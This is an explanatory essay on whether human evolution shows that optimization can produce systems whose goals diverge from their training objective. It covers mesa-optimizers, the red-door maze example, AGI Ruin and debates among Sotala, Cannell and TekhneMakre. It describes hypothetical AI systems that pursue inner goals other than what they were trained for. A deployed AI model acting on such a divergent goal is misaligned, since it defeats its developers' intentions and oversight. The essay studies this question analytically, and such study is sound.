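# Human Evolution as an Existence Proof That Optimization Can Produce Divergent Goals

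## Human evolution as a case of outer optimization

The evolution analogy uses humans as evidence in an argument about artificial intelligence (AI). Natural selection spread genes according to how well they replicated, yet the humans it produced mostly want other things, such as good food, sex, status and the company of people they love. Writers on AI risk conclude that a process that rewards one thing can produce a system that wants another, and that engineers should not assume an AI system will want what they trained it for. Some of them call humans an existence proof, meaning an example that shows such a mismatch is possible. Critics reply that showing a mismatch is possible does not show how likely it is. Defenders answer either that the human case shows more than a possibility or that it was never meant to stand alone.

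### Two processes that work by a score

In natural selection, offspring inherit their parents' features, and random genetic changes occasionally produce new variants. Most of these changes are harmful, but a few raise the average number of copies that their bearers leave, and those variants become more common while their rivals become rarer. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe this as a system of positive and negative feedback. Even a small advantage can spread a variant through a population. Suppose that one percent of a population carries a variant that makes ripe fruit taste sweeter, and that carriers leave five percent more offspring than non-carriers because they eat better. In the simplest model, where each offspring copies a single parent, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.05 per generation, and 99 percent of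 the population carries the variant after about 190 generations, without anyone having to aim at that result.

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces the task with pictures of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn that list into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A loss function measures how far its outputs lie from the right answers. The training procedure works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

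Δθ = −ε ∂J/∂θ

Here θ stands for the weights, J for the loss and ε for the step size. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and its output is 2w. The right answer is 6, and the loss is the squared error. At w = 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28 and cuts the loss to about 2.07, and further steps bring w closer to 3.

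Natural selection and gradient descent are both forms of outer optimization, a process that changes a system step by step according to a score. Selection depends on random changes, most of them useless, whereas gradient descent computes a helpful direction for all the weights at once. Anyone who argues from humans to AI systems assumes that such differences do not matter too much, and that assumption needs its own defence.

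### What the score rewards and what the product wants

The training objective is the score that determines what an outer optimization process keeps or changes. For a neural network it is the loss, or the reward if the network learns from rewards. For evolution the nearest analogue is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, both through its own offspring and through relatives who share those genes. Relatives count because they may carry the same variant. A full sister, for example, has a one-half chance of sharing a rare variant that her sibling inherited. Such a variant gains copies overall if it leads its bearer to have one fewer child and the sister to have three more, since three times one half is more than one.

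Calling fitness an analogue of a loss function requires two cautions. First, as Symons (1990) stresses in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, biologists apply fitness to a design and its average success, so one person's number of children is weak evidence of it. Second, nobody deliberately specified fitness the way an engineer specifies a loss function. Symons takes the strong view that fitness maximization exists neither in the organism's design nor in any designer.

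The inner goal is what the system produced by optimization pursues when it chooses among actions. Many products of optimization have none. The standard example, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), is a bottle cap, which pursues nothing even though its designer optimized it to keep water in. The paper places most organisms, such as plants, in the same class, because plants run fixed responses that selection shaped beforehand. Humans, by contrast, search among possible plans for one that gets them what they want.

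An inner goal can differ from the training objective even when the score contains no mistake. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy example in which an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn identical rewards in every training maze, so nothing in the training favours one goal over the other. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk competently to a red object.

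Divergence here means a difference between the inner goal and the training objective, in either motive or outcome. The agent that seeks red things diverges in motive from the start, but in outcome only when the doors change colour. For a hundred thousand years, humans could likewise have wanted something other than fitness and still have left about as many descendants as a creature that wanted only fitness.

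Much of the AI literature uses the vocabulary that Hubinger and colleagues introduced. They use "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", so a mesa-optimizer is one level below the process that produced it.

| Term in Hubinger and colleagues | Plain term | In human evolution | In machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base optimizer | Outer optimization process | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
| Base objective | Training objective | Inclusive genetic fitness | Loss or reward |
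| Mesa-optimizer | Produced system that pursues an inner goal | The human brain | A network that searches among plans |
| Mesa-objective | Inner goal | Food, sex, status, love | Whatever the training happened to instil |

The match is only approximate. A mesa-optimizer, by definition, searches internally for whatever scores best on an objective it represents explicitly. The term "inner goal" is less strict, and it leaves open whether the system has one objective or, as people seem to, several competing wants.

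### The human case in its standard form

Throughout human ancestry, selection favoured whatever spread genes. Animals without foresight cannot work out that a rich meal in autumn may help them have a child the following summer, so the gene variants that spread were ones that made useful things feel good immediately. Sweet and fatty food, sex, rank, allies and being near one's children all felt good, and in ancestral conditions these feelings fairly reliably promoted reproduction. When humans evolved the ability to plan far ahead, they planned for the things that already felt good. Technology then changed the conditions. Contraception separated sex from reproduction, but people still wanted sex, and those who learn about evolution do not usually adopt spreading their genes as a goal.

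That story makes one claim about motive and another about outcome, and the claim about motive is much safer. Inclusive genetic fitness is a twentieth-century concept, so nobody before then could have pursued it under that description. The usual evidence for the claim about outcome is low fertility. Symons observed in 1990 that people in industrial societies typically reproduce far below their potential, and that they do so by choice, since they can see couples of ordinary means raising very large families and decline to copy them. Writers still dispute whether this makes humans a failure in evolutionary terms, given how many humans there now are.

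### From biology to writing on AI

The idea began in a dispute over method. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, evolutionary psychology took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s around the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologists John Tooby and Donald Symons. Their opponents held that humans strive, knowingly or not, to maximize their reproduction, so they studied customs by comparing how many descendants people left. If Tibetan men who shared a wife left more descendants under certain conditions than men who did not, they took this to explain the custom.

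Symons answered that no such general striving could exist in the brain, because it would be like a chess program that consisted only of the rule "win". Selection builds a collection of specific mechanisms, each of which once solved a particular problem and keeps working in its own way whether or not it still helps. Tooby and Cosmides gave the point its best-known wording in 1992, writing that individual organisms "are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers". An adaptation here is an inherited mechanism of this sort. They thought that some of these mechanisms do pursue goals, but immediate ones, such as staying warm or protecting an infant. In their view, one should ask what mechanism makes Susan like salt on her eggs and how that mechanism fitted the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, not how she increases her fitness by salting them.

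Their clearest case resembles the maze with red doors. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) discuss a mechanism against incest that reduces sexual interest between people who spent their early childhood together. Among foragers, children who grew up side by side were usually kin, so the cue worked. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from a very early age, and those children grew up with little sexual interest in one another, although nothing prevented them from having healthy offspring together. The mechanism responds to childhood closeness, not to kinship itself. Tooby and Cosmides also warn that because the feedback in evolution looks a little like the pursuit of a goal, people come to treat evolution's supposed goal as the organism's own, a mistake that participants in the AI debate would later have to avoid.

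The work described so far was not about AI. It entered discussions of AI through Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s. His essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* takes its title and thesis from the 1992 sentence and adds the example of ice cream, which contains more sugar, salt and fat than any food our ancestors encountered. In its companion, *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), he asks why selection did not produce beings who care only about fitness. Such beings would have no use for sex with birth control and would give up sweets as soon as sweets did harm. His answer is the account above of near rewards and late-arriving planners, and he describes the result as one goal broken into "a thousand shards of desire". He thinks this splintering was good, because the alternative is a universe full of efficient replicators, so the essay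 is not a warning.

Hubinger and colleagues brought the human case into the technical discussion of machine learning in 2019, using evolution to illustrate the difference between a base objective and a mesa-objective. They suggest that the decision not to have children may be an example of behaviour that does badly by evolution's measure. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and concede that it would probably not survive close scrutiny. Their argument rests mainly on an analysis of when training would produce systems that search and what those systems would search for.

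Yudkowsky uses human evolution as evidence in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. In item 16, he argues that training a system hard on an exact loss function does not make that function the system's goal. He cites humans as the only known case and says there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same result again. He directs this argument against what he calls naive alignment proposals. In item 15, he adds that contraception broke the link between human wants and reproductive fitness, which farming had not done. He describes contraception as part of a burst of technology that came late and, by the standards of natural selection, almost instantly.

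*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the analogy a chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For". AI Frontiers, in its *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, presents the analogy as a warning against assuming that selecting for friendly answers must yield a friendly system. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used snacks as the example instead of contraceptives. He said that a taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, but after people invented Oreos and Doritos, a small gap between what humans pursued and what had helped them became a large one. This example shows divergence in outcome less clearly than contraception does, because someone who eats mostly junk food may have as many children as anyone else.

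Hanada's lecture notes for third- and fourth-year university students explain mesa-optimizers and then give "ourselves" as the famous example. They cite contraception and the taste for sweet food as signs that human objectives no longer match the objective of leaving offspring. The notes present this as settled background, without the caveat that Hubinger and colleagues attached.

### Whether, how often and why

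Arguments over the human case tend to confuse whether outer optimization can produce a divergent goal with how often it does. One clear instance would settle the first question, but it is weak evidence about what share of trained systems would develop divergent goals or how far those goals would diverge.

The writers who supplied the human case disagree about why selection did not give humans the goal of maximizing fitness. Tooby and Cosmides suspected in 1992 that no computational system could hold a goal like "maximize your fitness". If they were right, the lesson for AI may be narrow, since engineers can train for objectives that a system is able to represent. Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that a pure fitness-seeker is possible in principle, but that selection did not produce one because it works by small changes and could not rebuild a brain that already ran on rewards. If so, the lesson for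 AI depends largely on whether gradient descent has a similar limit. Item 21 of *AGI Ruin* gives a more general reason. Training corrects a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but does not correct a goal that happens to score well in training, however far that goal departs from the objective elsewhere. This would apply to gradient descent as much as to selection.

A sound explanation of this last kind could make the human case evidence about how often optimization produces divergent goals. Without one, the human case shows that divergence can happen, and people still disagree about how much that alone should change estimates of how often it will.

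## What an existence proof establishes

In mathematics, an existence proof shows that at least one thing of a certain kind exists, and the simplest way to give one is to produce an example. The formula n² + n + 41 yields a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it yields 1,681, which is 41 × 41. That single case proves that exceptions exist, and so refutes the claim that the formula always yields primes, but it doesn't show how common the exceptions are. The share of primes falls toward zero as n grows, which the case n = 40 alone can't establish.

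Writers who call humans an existence proof offer them as a single example of an optimized system whose motives differ from the objective it was optimized for. The argument requires only this difference in motive, so it does not depend on low birth rates or any other difference in outcome.

### Some, all and none

People make several claims about what outer optimization produces, and one divergent system settles only two of them.

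| Claim | What it holds | Effect of one divergent system |
|---|---|---|
| Existence claim | Some systems do not come to pursue their training objective | Proves it |
| Strict claim | A system optimized for an objective must come to pursue that objective | Refutes it |
| Default claim | A system usually comes to pursue roughly its training objective | Leaves it open |
| Frequency claim | Outer optimization produces divergent goals at some stated rate, such as most of the time | Rules out only a rate of exactly zero |
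| Reverse of the strict claim | No system ever comes to pursue its training objective | Leaves it open |

Refuting the claim that no system acquires its training objective would require an example of one that did. If some systems acquire their training objectives and others don't, then it is false that all systems do and false that none do, but the proportion that do could still be almost anything.

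Doctors face the same situation when a new drug causes its first bad reaction. Suppose the maker of an antibiotic says that it never causes hives. A patient breaks out in hives an hour after taking it, recovers, and breaks out again after a second dose under supervision. The maker's claim is now false, however many other patients take the drug without getting hives. But the drug might affect one patient in fifty or one in five million. To estimate the rate, her doctor would need to know how many people took the drug and how reliably clinics report hives. If 20,000 people took it and clinics would have reported every case, 1 in 20,000 is a reasonable first guess, but most of the information for that guess comes from the 19,999 patients who didn't get hives.

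*AGI Ruin* itself calls human evolution the only known case of its kind, so there is no larger group of planning minds produced by outer optimization in which to count how many developed goals that diverged from what they were optimized for.

### Possible in what sense

"Possible" has at least three meanings here. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and possible under natural law if the laws of physics also permit it. In the third and most demanding sense, something is possible if a particular process can produce it under realistic conditions. Shaking a bag of letter tiles onto a table could produce a sonnet without violating logic or physics, but nobody will ever see it happen.

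An actual case proves that something is possible under natural law, since whatever happens must be allowed by those laws. It also proves that a particular process can produce the thing in practice, but only for the process that actually produced it. A poet's sonnet, for example, doesn't show that drawing letter tiles from a bag could produce one. Humans prove that natural selection, with the time and materials it had, could produce a planner with a divergent goal. They don't prove that gradient descent can do so with the networks and data that engineers use, which is the question people who build AI systems care about.

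The difference can also weaken the human case as evidence. *the evolution argument sucks*, a post critical of the analogy, argues that selection may have had no way to encode a goal as abstract as genetic fitness in a genome of reasonable size, although a brain could certainly hold that goal. If so, selection failed at a task that gradient descent does not face, since gradient descent adjusts the network itself. The post still accepts the existence proof. It agrees that a process that selects things by some criterion can produce something whose goals are not to satisfy that criterion, but it holds that we can learn little more than this from evolution.

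### Explaining how something could happen

Philosophers of science have studied arguments about possibility mostly as a kind of explanation. Dray (1957), in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, uses an example from a radio broadcast of a baseball game. The announcer said that a long fly ball was going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high could not see how this was possible. The explanation was that the fielder had run up the ladder of the scorekeeper's high platform at the back of the field.

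Dray calls this a how-possibly explanation. The listeners had good grounds for thinking that the catch could not have happened, and the ladder removes those grounds. A why-necessarily explanation would also need to show that the catch had to happen. The ladder does not show that the fielder was bound to catch the ball, or that fielders at that ground usually catch such balls, but Dray thinks the explanation is complete without this because the listeners had not asked for it. He adds that someone can rebut the presumption that one law governs an event without showing that a different law governs it. In the argument about AI, a person can therefore use humans to reject the rule "trained for X, so wants X" without accepting the rule "trained for X, so wants something else".

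Some writers move from the first position to something like the second. A passage in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* goes from the examples of condoms and the enjoyment of good food to the claim that alignment properties "predictably fail to generalize with the capabilities". "Predictably" implies a regularity, which one species cannot establish without a reason to think that other systems would behave the same way.

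That reason would have to come from an account of how the divergence arose. *How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible, and treats the distinction as a test for any good theory of such explanations. The announcer's report showed only that the event was possible, while the ladder explained how. Only the ladder helps with other grounds, because a listener who knows about it can check whether another ground has one. The fact that humans do not pursue fitness is like the announcer's report. A candidate for the ladder is the account in which selection attached good feelings to food and sex long before any animal could plan for descendants. With that account, a researcher can look in a trained network for simple goals that formed early and scored well enough to survive.

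Later philosophers of biology mostly came to regard how-possibly explanations as unfinished. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, traces this view to Robert Brandon, who in 1990 listed the evidence that a full explanation of an adaptation would need:

- evidence that selection acted on the trait
- an ecological reason why it did
- evidence that the trait is heritable
- information about the structure of the population, including the flow of genes within it
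- evidence of which form of the trait came first

An explanation with only some of this evidence shows how a trait could have arisen, but Brandon considers it incomplete until the rest is found. In 1991, David Resnik also considered such explanations incomplete but valued them for setting a research agenda. Pearson thinks some are complete, depending on what the audience wanted to know.

Brandon's list is a fair standard for anyone explaining why humans love sugar, but the existence proof does not have to meet it. Even if the usual story about ripe fruit and scarce calories were wrong, selection would still have produced humans, and humans would still not pursue genetic fitness. The story matters when a writer argues that gradient descent will go wrong for the same reason, and that writer does have to meet all or most of Brandon's standard.

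### Proof-of-concept models

Biologists also use mathematics to show what is possible. In a proof-of-concept model, they write down the assumptions behind a verbal argument and work out whether the claimed result follows. Some biologists ask how such models could be tested against data. *Not Just a Theory* (Servedio, Brandvain and colleagues, 2014) replies that the model is itself a test of the argument's logic. For example, biologists long assumed that living among relatives, as animals do when they stay near their birthplace, is enough on its own to help indiscriminate altruism evolve. A simple model by P. D. Taylor showed that it is not, because relatives who live close together also compete with one another, and this competition exactly cancels the benefit.

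Other models show that a result can occur, and readers easily take too much from them. A model may set out the conditions under which one species splits into two, but Servedio and colleagues ask whether that set of conditions is "big" or "little". Only observation can settle this, by showing which assumptions nature commonly meets. In theory, for example, new species form much more easily when the same genes control the barriers that act before mating and those that act after it. Biologists have found a growing number of species where this is so, but each case takes careful experiments to establish. In 2014 Servedio and colleagues thought that a rigorous test of how often it plays a part in speciation was still far off. The conditions can also turn out to be rare. Biologists had long thought that antagonism between species, such as that between parasites and their hosts, helps to explain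 why sex evolved. Sarah Otto and Scott Nuismer then used a model to show that such antagonism selects for sex only under particular conditions, which are probably rather rare.

The maze with red doors, from the earlier work of Hubinger and colleagues, plays roughly the same role in machine learning as these models do in biology. Patrick Forber, whose 2010 account Pearson summarizes, would call the maze a global how-possibly explanation, which leaves out all particulars and shows only that an outcome is consistent with a set of assumptions. He contrasts this with a local explanation, which refers to actual things in the world. The maze example is sound, but it doesn't show how often real training data contain a coincidence like the one between doors and redness.

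Human evolution really happened, so its conditions are realistic. But nobody wrote those conditions down as assumptions, and it is hard to tell which of them mattered. Selection worked through genomes, on small random changes, over a very long time, on animals that for most of that time could not represent the idea of fitness. Any of these might be the reason that humans ended up with goals other than fitness, and some have no counterpart in machine learning. It helps to use the maze and the human case together, since the maze supplies a mechanism and the human case shows that divergence occurs outside a thought experiment. Showing that the same mechanism operated in humans would still take further evidence.

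### The rebuttal, premise by premise

In debates about AI, people mostly use the human case to answer someone who says that a system will simply do what its makers trained it to do. Written out in full, that reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Engineers optimized this system for X.
2. Any system that an outer optimization process shapes for X comes to pursue X.
3. So this system pursues X.

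The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. Premise 1 is usually true, provided that X is what the training actually scored, which may differ from what the engineers hoped for. Premise 2 is the strict claim. Let O(s, X) mean that an outer optimization process shaped the system s for X, and let P(s, X) mean that s pursues X. Premise 2 then reads:

for every s and every X, if O(s, X) then P(s, X)

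Humans are a case in which O(humans, fitness) is true and P(humans, fitness) is false. Premise 2 is therefore false as a general law.

A defender can respond by narrowing it. Let G(s, X) mean that gradient descent, specifically, shaped s for X, and put G in place of O:

for every s and every X, if G(s, X) then P(s, X)

The narrower rule, that every network trained by gradient descent comes to pursue its training objective, implies nothing about humans, because gradient descent did not shape them. Someone can therefore accept every fact about human evolution and still believe the rule without contradiction.

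The defender can no longer justify this belief just by saying that engineers optimized the system for X, because selection optimized humans for fitness and they did not come to pursue it. The defender must now explain why gradient descent in particular would instil the objective it trains on.

Removing the support for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false. Suppose a hiker says that a mushroom is safe to eat because all white mushrooms are safe, and a friend points out that destroying angels are white and deadly. The mushroom may still be harmless, and the friend's point does not establish how likely it is to be poisonous. But the hiker now has no grounds for calling it safe, and should not eat it without finding some. The human case puts a developer whose safety plan consists of premise 2 in the same position.

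The usual wording of the argument hides this difference. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, which criticizes the argument, summarizes it in three steps: evolution optimized humans for genetic fitness, humans did not end up explicitly optimizing for it, and therefore, even if people optimize an AI for X, they "shouldn't expect it to explicitly optimize for X". This conclusion could mean that people have no good reason to expect the AI to optimize for X, or that they should expect it to pursue something else. The human case supports the first, weaker reading well, at least against someone whose only reason for the expectation was premise 2. The second reading needs a good deal more support, and much of the disagreement between critics and defenders of the analogy seems to come from reading the conclusion differently.

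In item 16 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues against proposals that assume heavy optimization on a simple concept gives "perfect inner alignment on that concept". The human case refutes that assumption, but this target is narrower than many summaries suggest. A developer who expects only that the system will usually come to care roughly about the right thing is making the default claim, which one counterexample does not contradict. The developer still needs evidence that this usually happens, and premise 2 does not provide it.

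The narrower rule can also be challenged from within machine learning, without mentioning evolution. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a common belief that a model trained to minimize a loss or maximize a reward will act in a way that optimizes that objective, and calls it the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. This assumption is more about how the model acts than about its motives. The paper replies that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization always keep a model from satisfying its objective perfectly. This is a good argument against a claim of perfection. The paper also infers that nobody can robustly implement an intended goal in an AI system. That is harder to accept on these grounds alone, because a system that pursues the right goal but makes small mistakes also falls short of a perfect score.

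### The transfer premise

Drawing a positive conclusion about AI systems from human evolution requires the transfer premise, the assumption that what held for natural selection also holds, to some degree, for AI training. Arguing from humans that gradient descent can produce divergent goals requires this premise. Arguing that it often will also requires an estimate of how often such goals arise. Refuting premise 2 as a general law does not require the transfer premise, because natural selection is one of the processes that premise 2 covers.

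Such a premise has to be right about the feature that caused the result, as the case of the patient with hives shows. Suppose her doctor is considering a second antibiotic that shares a ring of atoms with the first. If her immune system reacts to the ring, she should avoid the second drug too, but if it reacts to a side chain that only the first drug has, her history is little evidence about the second. Servedio and colleagues draw a similar distinction in biological models between critical assumptions, which are integral to the hypothesis, and logistical ones, such as an infinitely large population, which mainly keep the mathematics manageable. Critics and defenders of the evolution analogy agree that selection and gradient descent differ in many respects, but they disagree about which differences are critical.

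Yudkowsky's candidate for the shared feature, from item 21, is that neither process corrects a goal that happens to score well in the cases that arise. For example, suppose a curve-fitting procedure scores functions on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, where the right outputs are 0, 1 and 2. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2) both score perfectly, because the added term in g is zero at all three inputs, so the score cannot separate them however long the training runs. At x = 3, which was not in the training set, f gives 3 and g gives 9.

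A reader commenting on *the evolution argument sucks* takes this point to be the real argument and evolution to be one piece of evidence for it, perhaps the central one. The reader argues that a low loss does not reveal how a system achieves it, so people cannot infer much about how the system will behave in conditions unlike those of its training until they study it further. This argument needs no transfer premise, since it applies directly to gradient descent. But it supports only the weaker reading of "shouldn't expect", because both f and g fit the data and the scores are no evidence that the procedure will settle on g.

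Something other than the score has to decide between them, and a defender of gradient descent could find the reason they need there. If the procedure reliably favours simpler functions, it will pick f, and someone who knows this can predict the output at x = 3 with some confidence. A defender would have to show that, similarly, gradient descent tends to find the intended goal among all the goals that would earn a high score. Yudkowsky anticipates replies based on particular differences between evolution and gradient descent, such as the claim that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. In item 15, he answers that people who make these replies give great weight to cases in which no outer optimization process produced a general intelligence, and little weight to the one case in which it did. That is a reasonable complaint about someone who ignores the human case altogether,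 but it does not show that the differences are irrelevant. A defender can answer it by explaining exactly how one of those differences would prevent the divergence.

A single trained network with a clearly divergent goal would prove that gradient descent can produce such goals, without any appeal to human evolution. The premise that findings about evolution transfer to gradient descent would then matter only to people who want the human case to show something the network does not, such as what happens to a system's goals when its abilities grow far beyond those it had while it was being optimized.

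## Whether humans diverged from what evolution selected for

Humans refute the strict claim only if natural selection had something that deserves to be called an objective and humans do not pursue it. Critics have disputed both conditions. Some say that selection never had an objective for humans to depart from, and others say that humans have met selection's objective better than almost any other animal.

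### Whether selection had an objective

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Kaj Sotala argues that evolution did not optimize humans for fitness. In his view, selection favours particular traits, which change with the environment. Most peppered moths in England were light-coloured until soot blackened some cities. Dark moths then became common there because they were harder for birds to see, and when pollution fell, light moths became more common again. Selection favoured opposite colours at different times, although a biologist would say it favoured the fitter moths throughout.

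Sotala's main example is an imaginary breeder who likes pale moths. One gene controls colour, and 100 moths carry 120 copies of its light version and 80 of its dark version. The breeder picks the 80 moths that look pale to him, and each passes on 100 copies of the gene. The next generation gets 5,400 light copies and 2,600 dark ones, so the fitness of each version, the number of copies left by each original copy, is 45 for light and 32.5 for dark. But the breeder wanted pale moths, and it would be odd to say that he was optimizing for fitness. The fitness figures only measure how strongly his choices favoured paleness. The calculation is the same when birds do the choosing, so Sotala concludes that in the wild, too, fitness is only a measure of selection.

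Some biological theory supports him. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness can measure the intensity of selection. It adds that one can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

A commenter on Sotala's essay accepts most of his biology but rejects his inference from a breeder who selects moths by colour to birds that do the same in the wild. The breeder could pick a colour at random, and the moths' reproduction would then depend on his choice. In the wild, soot in the cities determines which colour helps moths survive and reproduce, and that colour wins. The commenter therefore argues that survival and reproduction have a better claim than any colour to be what the process optimizes. Another commenter points out that selection favours the rule "long fur in the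 cold, short fur in the heat" in both climates, and that some animals follow such rules.

This defence is fairly convincing. Knowing that selection favours whatever reproduces best lets someone work out which colour will spread when the soot arrives, whereas a list of the colours that spread in the past would not help.

Sotala also points out that selection sometimes lowers a population's average fitness. A bush that grows a trunk shades its neighbours and takes their water, so trees replace bushes. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and put resources into wood that used to go into fruit, so the average plant leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did. This is a good reason not to say that selection maximizes the success of a whole population, but it is consistent with the narrower claim that selection favours whichever variant out-reproduces its rivals, as the plants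 with trunks did.

Many biologists still treat fitness as more than a measure. In *Adaptation and Inclusive Fitness*, West and Gardner defend inclusive fitness as the most general theory for explaining adaptation, and say that its critics have no equally valid account of what organisms should appear designed to maximize. Organisms could appear designed to maximize inclusive fitness without wanting to, so this claim gives the existence proof an objective but doesn't settle whether anyone pursues it.

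If Sotala is right that selection's target was a collection of traits, such as caring for one's children or feeling jealous in some circumstances, then humans have hardly diverged, because most people still have these traits. But this standard makes a match almost automatic, since survivors will always have the traits that selection favoured. One commenter could not see what false prediction such a view might make. By the same standard, the agent in the maze with red doors has not diverged from its training, which favoured walking toward red things, even though the engineer wanted it to find doors.

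In later comments, Sotala narrows the disagreement considerably. He accepts that human drives keep operating after their effects on fitness have changed, and that training an AI system to pursue X in one context therefore gives no particular reason to expect it to pursue X in a very different one. He objects to the stronger claim that humans now do things completely divorced from their original objective, and that this gives strong reason to expect the same of AI.

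### A score without anyone keeping it

*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* is an October 2023 dialogue between Jacob Cannell, who thinks evolution succeeded with humans, and TekhneMakre, who thinks it did not. TekhneMakre concedes that evolution has no utility function, meaning a ranking of possible futures from better to worse. Evolution does not plan ahead, and nothing in it makes one long-run future preferable to another. TekhneMakre compares it to a program that searches for computer chip layouts with little delay. The program narrows the possible layouts enormously but does nothing about the rest of the world.

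TekhneMakre then distinguishes two relationships that people call misalignment. An agent is "values-misaligned" with its maker if it tramples on the maker's goals, which is possible only if the maker has goals. An agent is "selection-misaligned" with a process if the process selected for X and the agent pursues Y. On this view, evolution has no goals, so humans can only be selection-misaligned with it. Cannell disagrees about the wording because he thinks any process that reliably pushes a population in one direction has a utility function in the sense that matters.

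The concession that nobody wanted anything from evolution barely weakens the existence proof, which depends on a score having determined what the process kept, not on anyone having cared about the score. It does limit what the human case can illustrate. AI developers want something from their systems and can fail to get it in two ways. A system may not pursue the score it was trained on, or it may pursue that score when the score is a poor measure of what the developers wanted. Evolution offers no example of the second problem, because there was no intended goal to compare its score with.

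*the evolution argument sucks*, the critical post from early 2026, says that writers on AI risk often misdescribe what selection rewards. It objects to a passage in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* saying that people may care about passing on some of their traits but not about genes. The post argues that passing on traits is what propagating genes means, and that selection does not reward copies of the DNA molecule as such. If it did, animals could easily improve their fitness by storing extra copies of the genome in every cell. They generally don't, and human red blood cells even get rid of their nuclei. The post adds that most people want the future to contain many people who resemble them in body and mind, and concludes that humans are "(somewhat)" aligned with the task of propagating their genes.

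The point about molecules is correct, and writers should stop asking whether people love their DNA. The conclusion about alignment is weaker. A person who hopes humans will exist in a thousand years can be just as satisfied by their neighbours' descendants as by their own. A variant succeeds under selection by becoming more common than its rivals, and a general wish for humanity to continue does nothing to bring that about.

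### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Cannell argues that evolution succeeded with humans, and he proposes to judge the outcome by how many copies of human genes exist. On a scale where a typical great ape species would be expected to score 1, he puts humans above 10,000. The United Nations (2024) put the world's population at 8.2 billion in 2024, so his figure holds if a typical great ape species has fewer than 820,000 members, as every other living great ape species does.

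In the dialogue he gives the argument in symbols. Let B stand for what human brains pursue, E for the score by evolution's standard and W for the state of the world. People changed the world from W₀ to W_T by pursuing B:

W_T = opt(W₀, B), and E(W_T) is very large

Cannell says that any difference between what people pursue and what evolution selected for has done little harm to human fitness, which he considers the only standard that matters. He thinks critics who complain that people don't consciously calculate their fitness are objecting to a detail of a design that works. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and he expects that one that tried to reason everything out from the goal of fitness would have done worse than one that pursues food, sex and friendship.

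TekhneMakre answers that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not genes that make the population larger, and describes a gene that spreads even though it eventually makes the population shrink. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each animal has a single parent, and that in a population without the gene each animal leaves 1.2 surviving offspring. Carriers always leave 10 percent more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene takes over. But the gene also harms everyone around its carriers, and when all animals carry it, this harm halves everyone's reproduction. Each animal then leaves 1.2 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.66 offspring, and the population shrinks by about a third every generation until it is extinct.

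Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, which produces defences against such genes. TekhneMakre accepts that this happens but thinks that competition within the species shaped nearly all of human design. If so, the size of the human population was never the measure of evolutionary success, and a large population is at best a side effect of that success.

A comment on Cannell's post gives what may be the clearest reason not to infer motives from population size. The commenter says that only cattle exceed humans in total body mass, and that they do so because people breed them for food. Cattle did not get there by trying to spread their genes. Humans did much more to increase their own numbers, but they did it through farming and medicine, which they wanted mainly so they could eat and stay alive.

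Cannell also argues that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, we would expect to find archaeological traces of earlier civilizations, perhaps of dinosaurs or elephants, that stopped breeding as they became more intelligent. Nobody has found any, but their absence is informative only if other species became intelligent enough to build civilizations, and there is no sign that any did.

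The success may not last. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent probability that the world's population will peak this century, and projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. A newer estimate by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, described in Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, puts the peak at around nine billion in about 2056. TekhneMakre expects humans to score very low on fitness once they have the power to get what they want. Cannell says that this assumes the conclusion, and that only the record so far should count.

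Cannell is right about the species so far, and even a long decline would take a while to change that. If world fertility fell to 1.5 births per woman and stayed there, each generation would be about 71 percent as large as the one before, and the population would take about 27 generations, or roughly eight centuries, to shrink by a factor of 10,000. Groups that have more children would probably replace the others well before then.

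### Chances that people pass up

Cannell regards individuals' failures to reproduce as irrelevant, because in many species only a small fraction of animals reproduce. TekhneMakre thinks it matters why they fail. A stag that loses every fight tried to mate and could not, whereas many people know they could easily have more children and choose not to.

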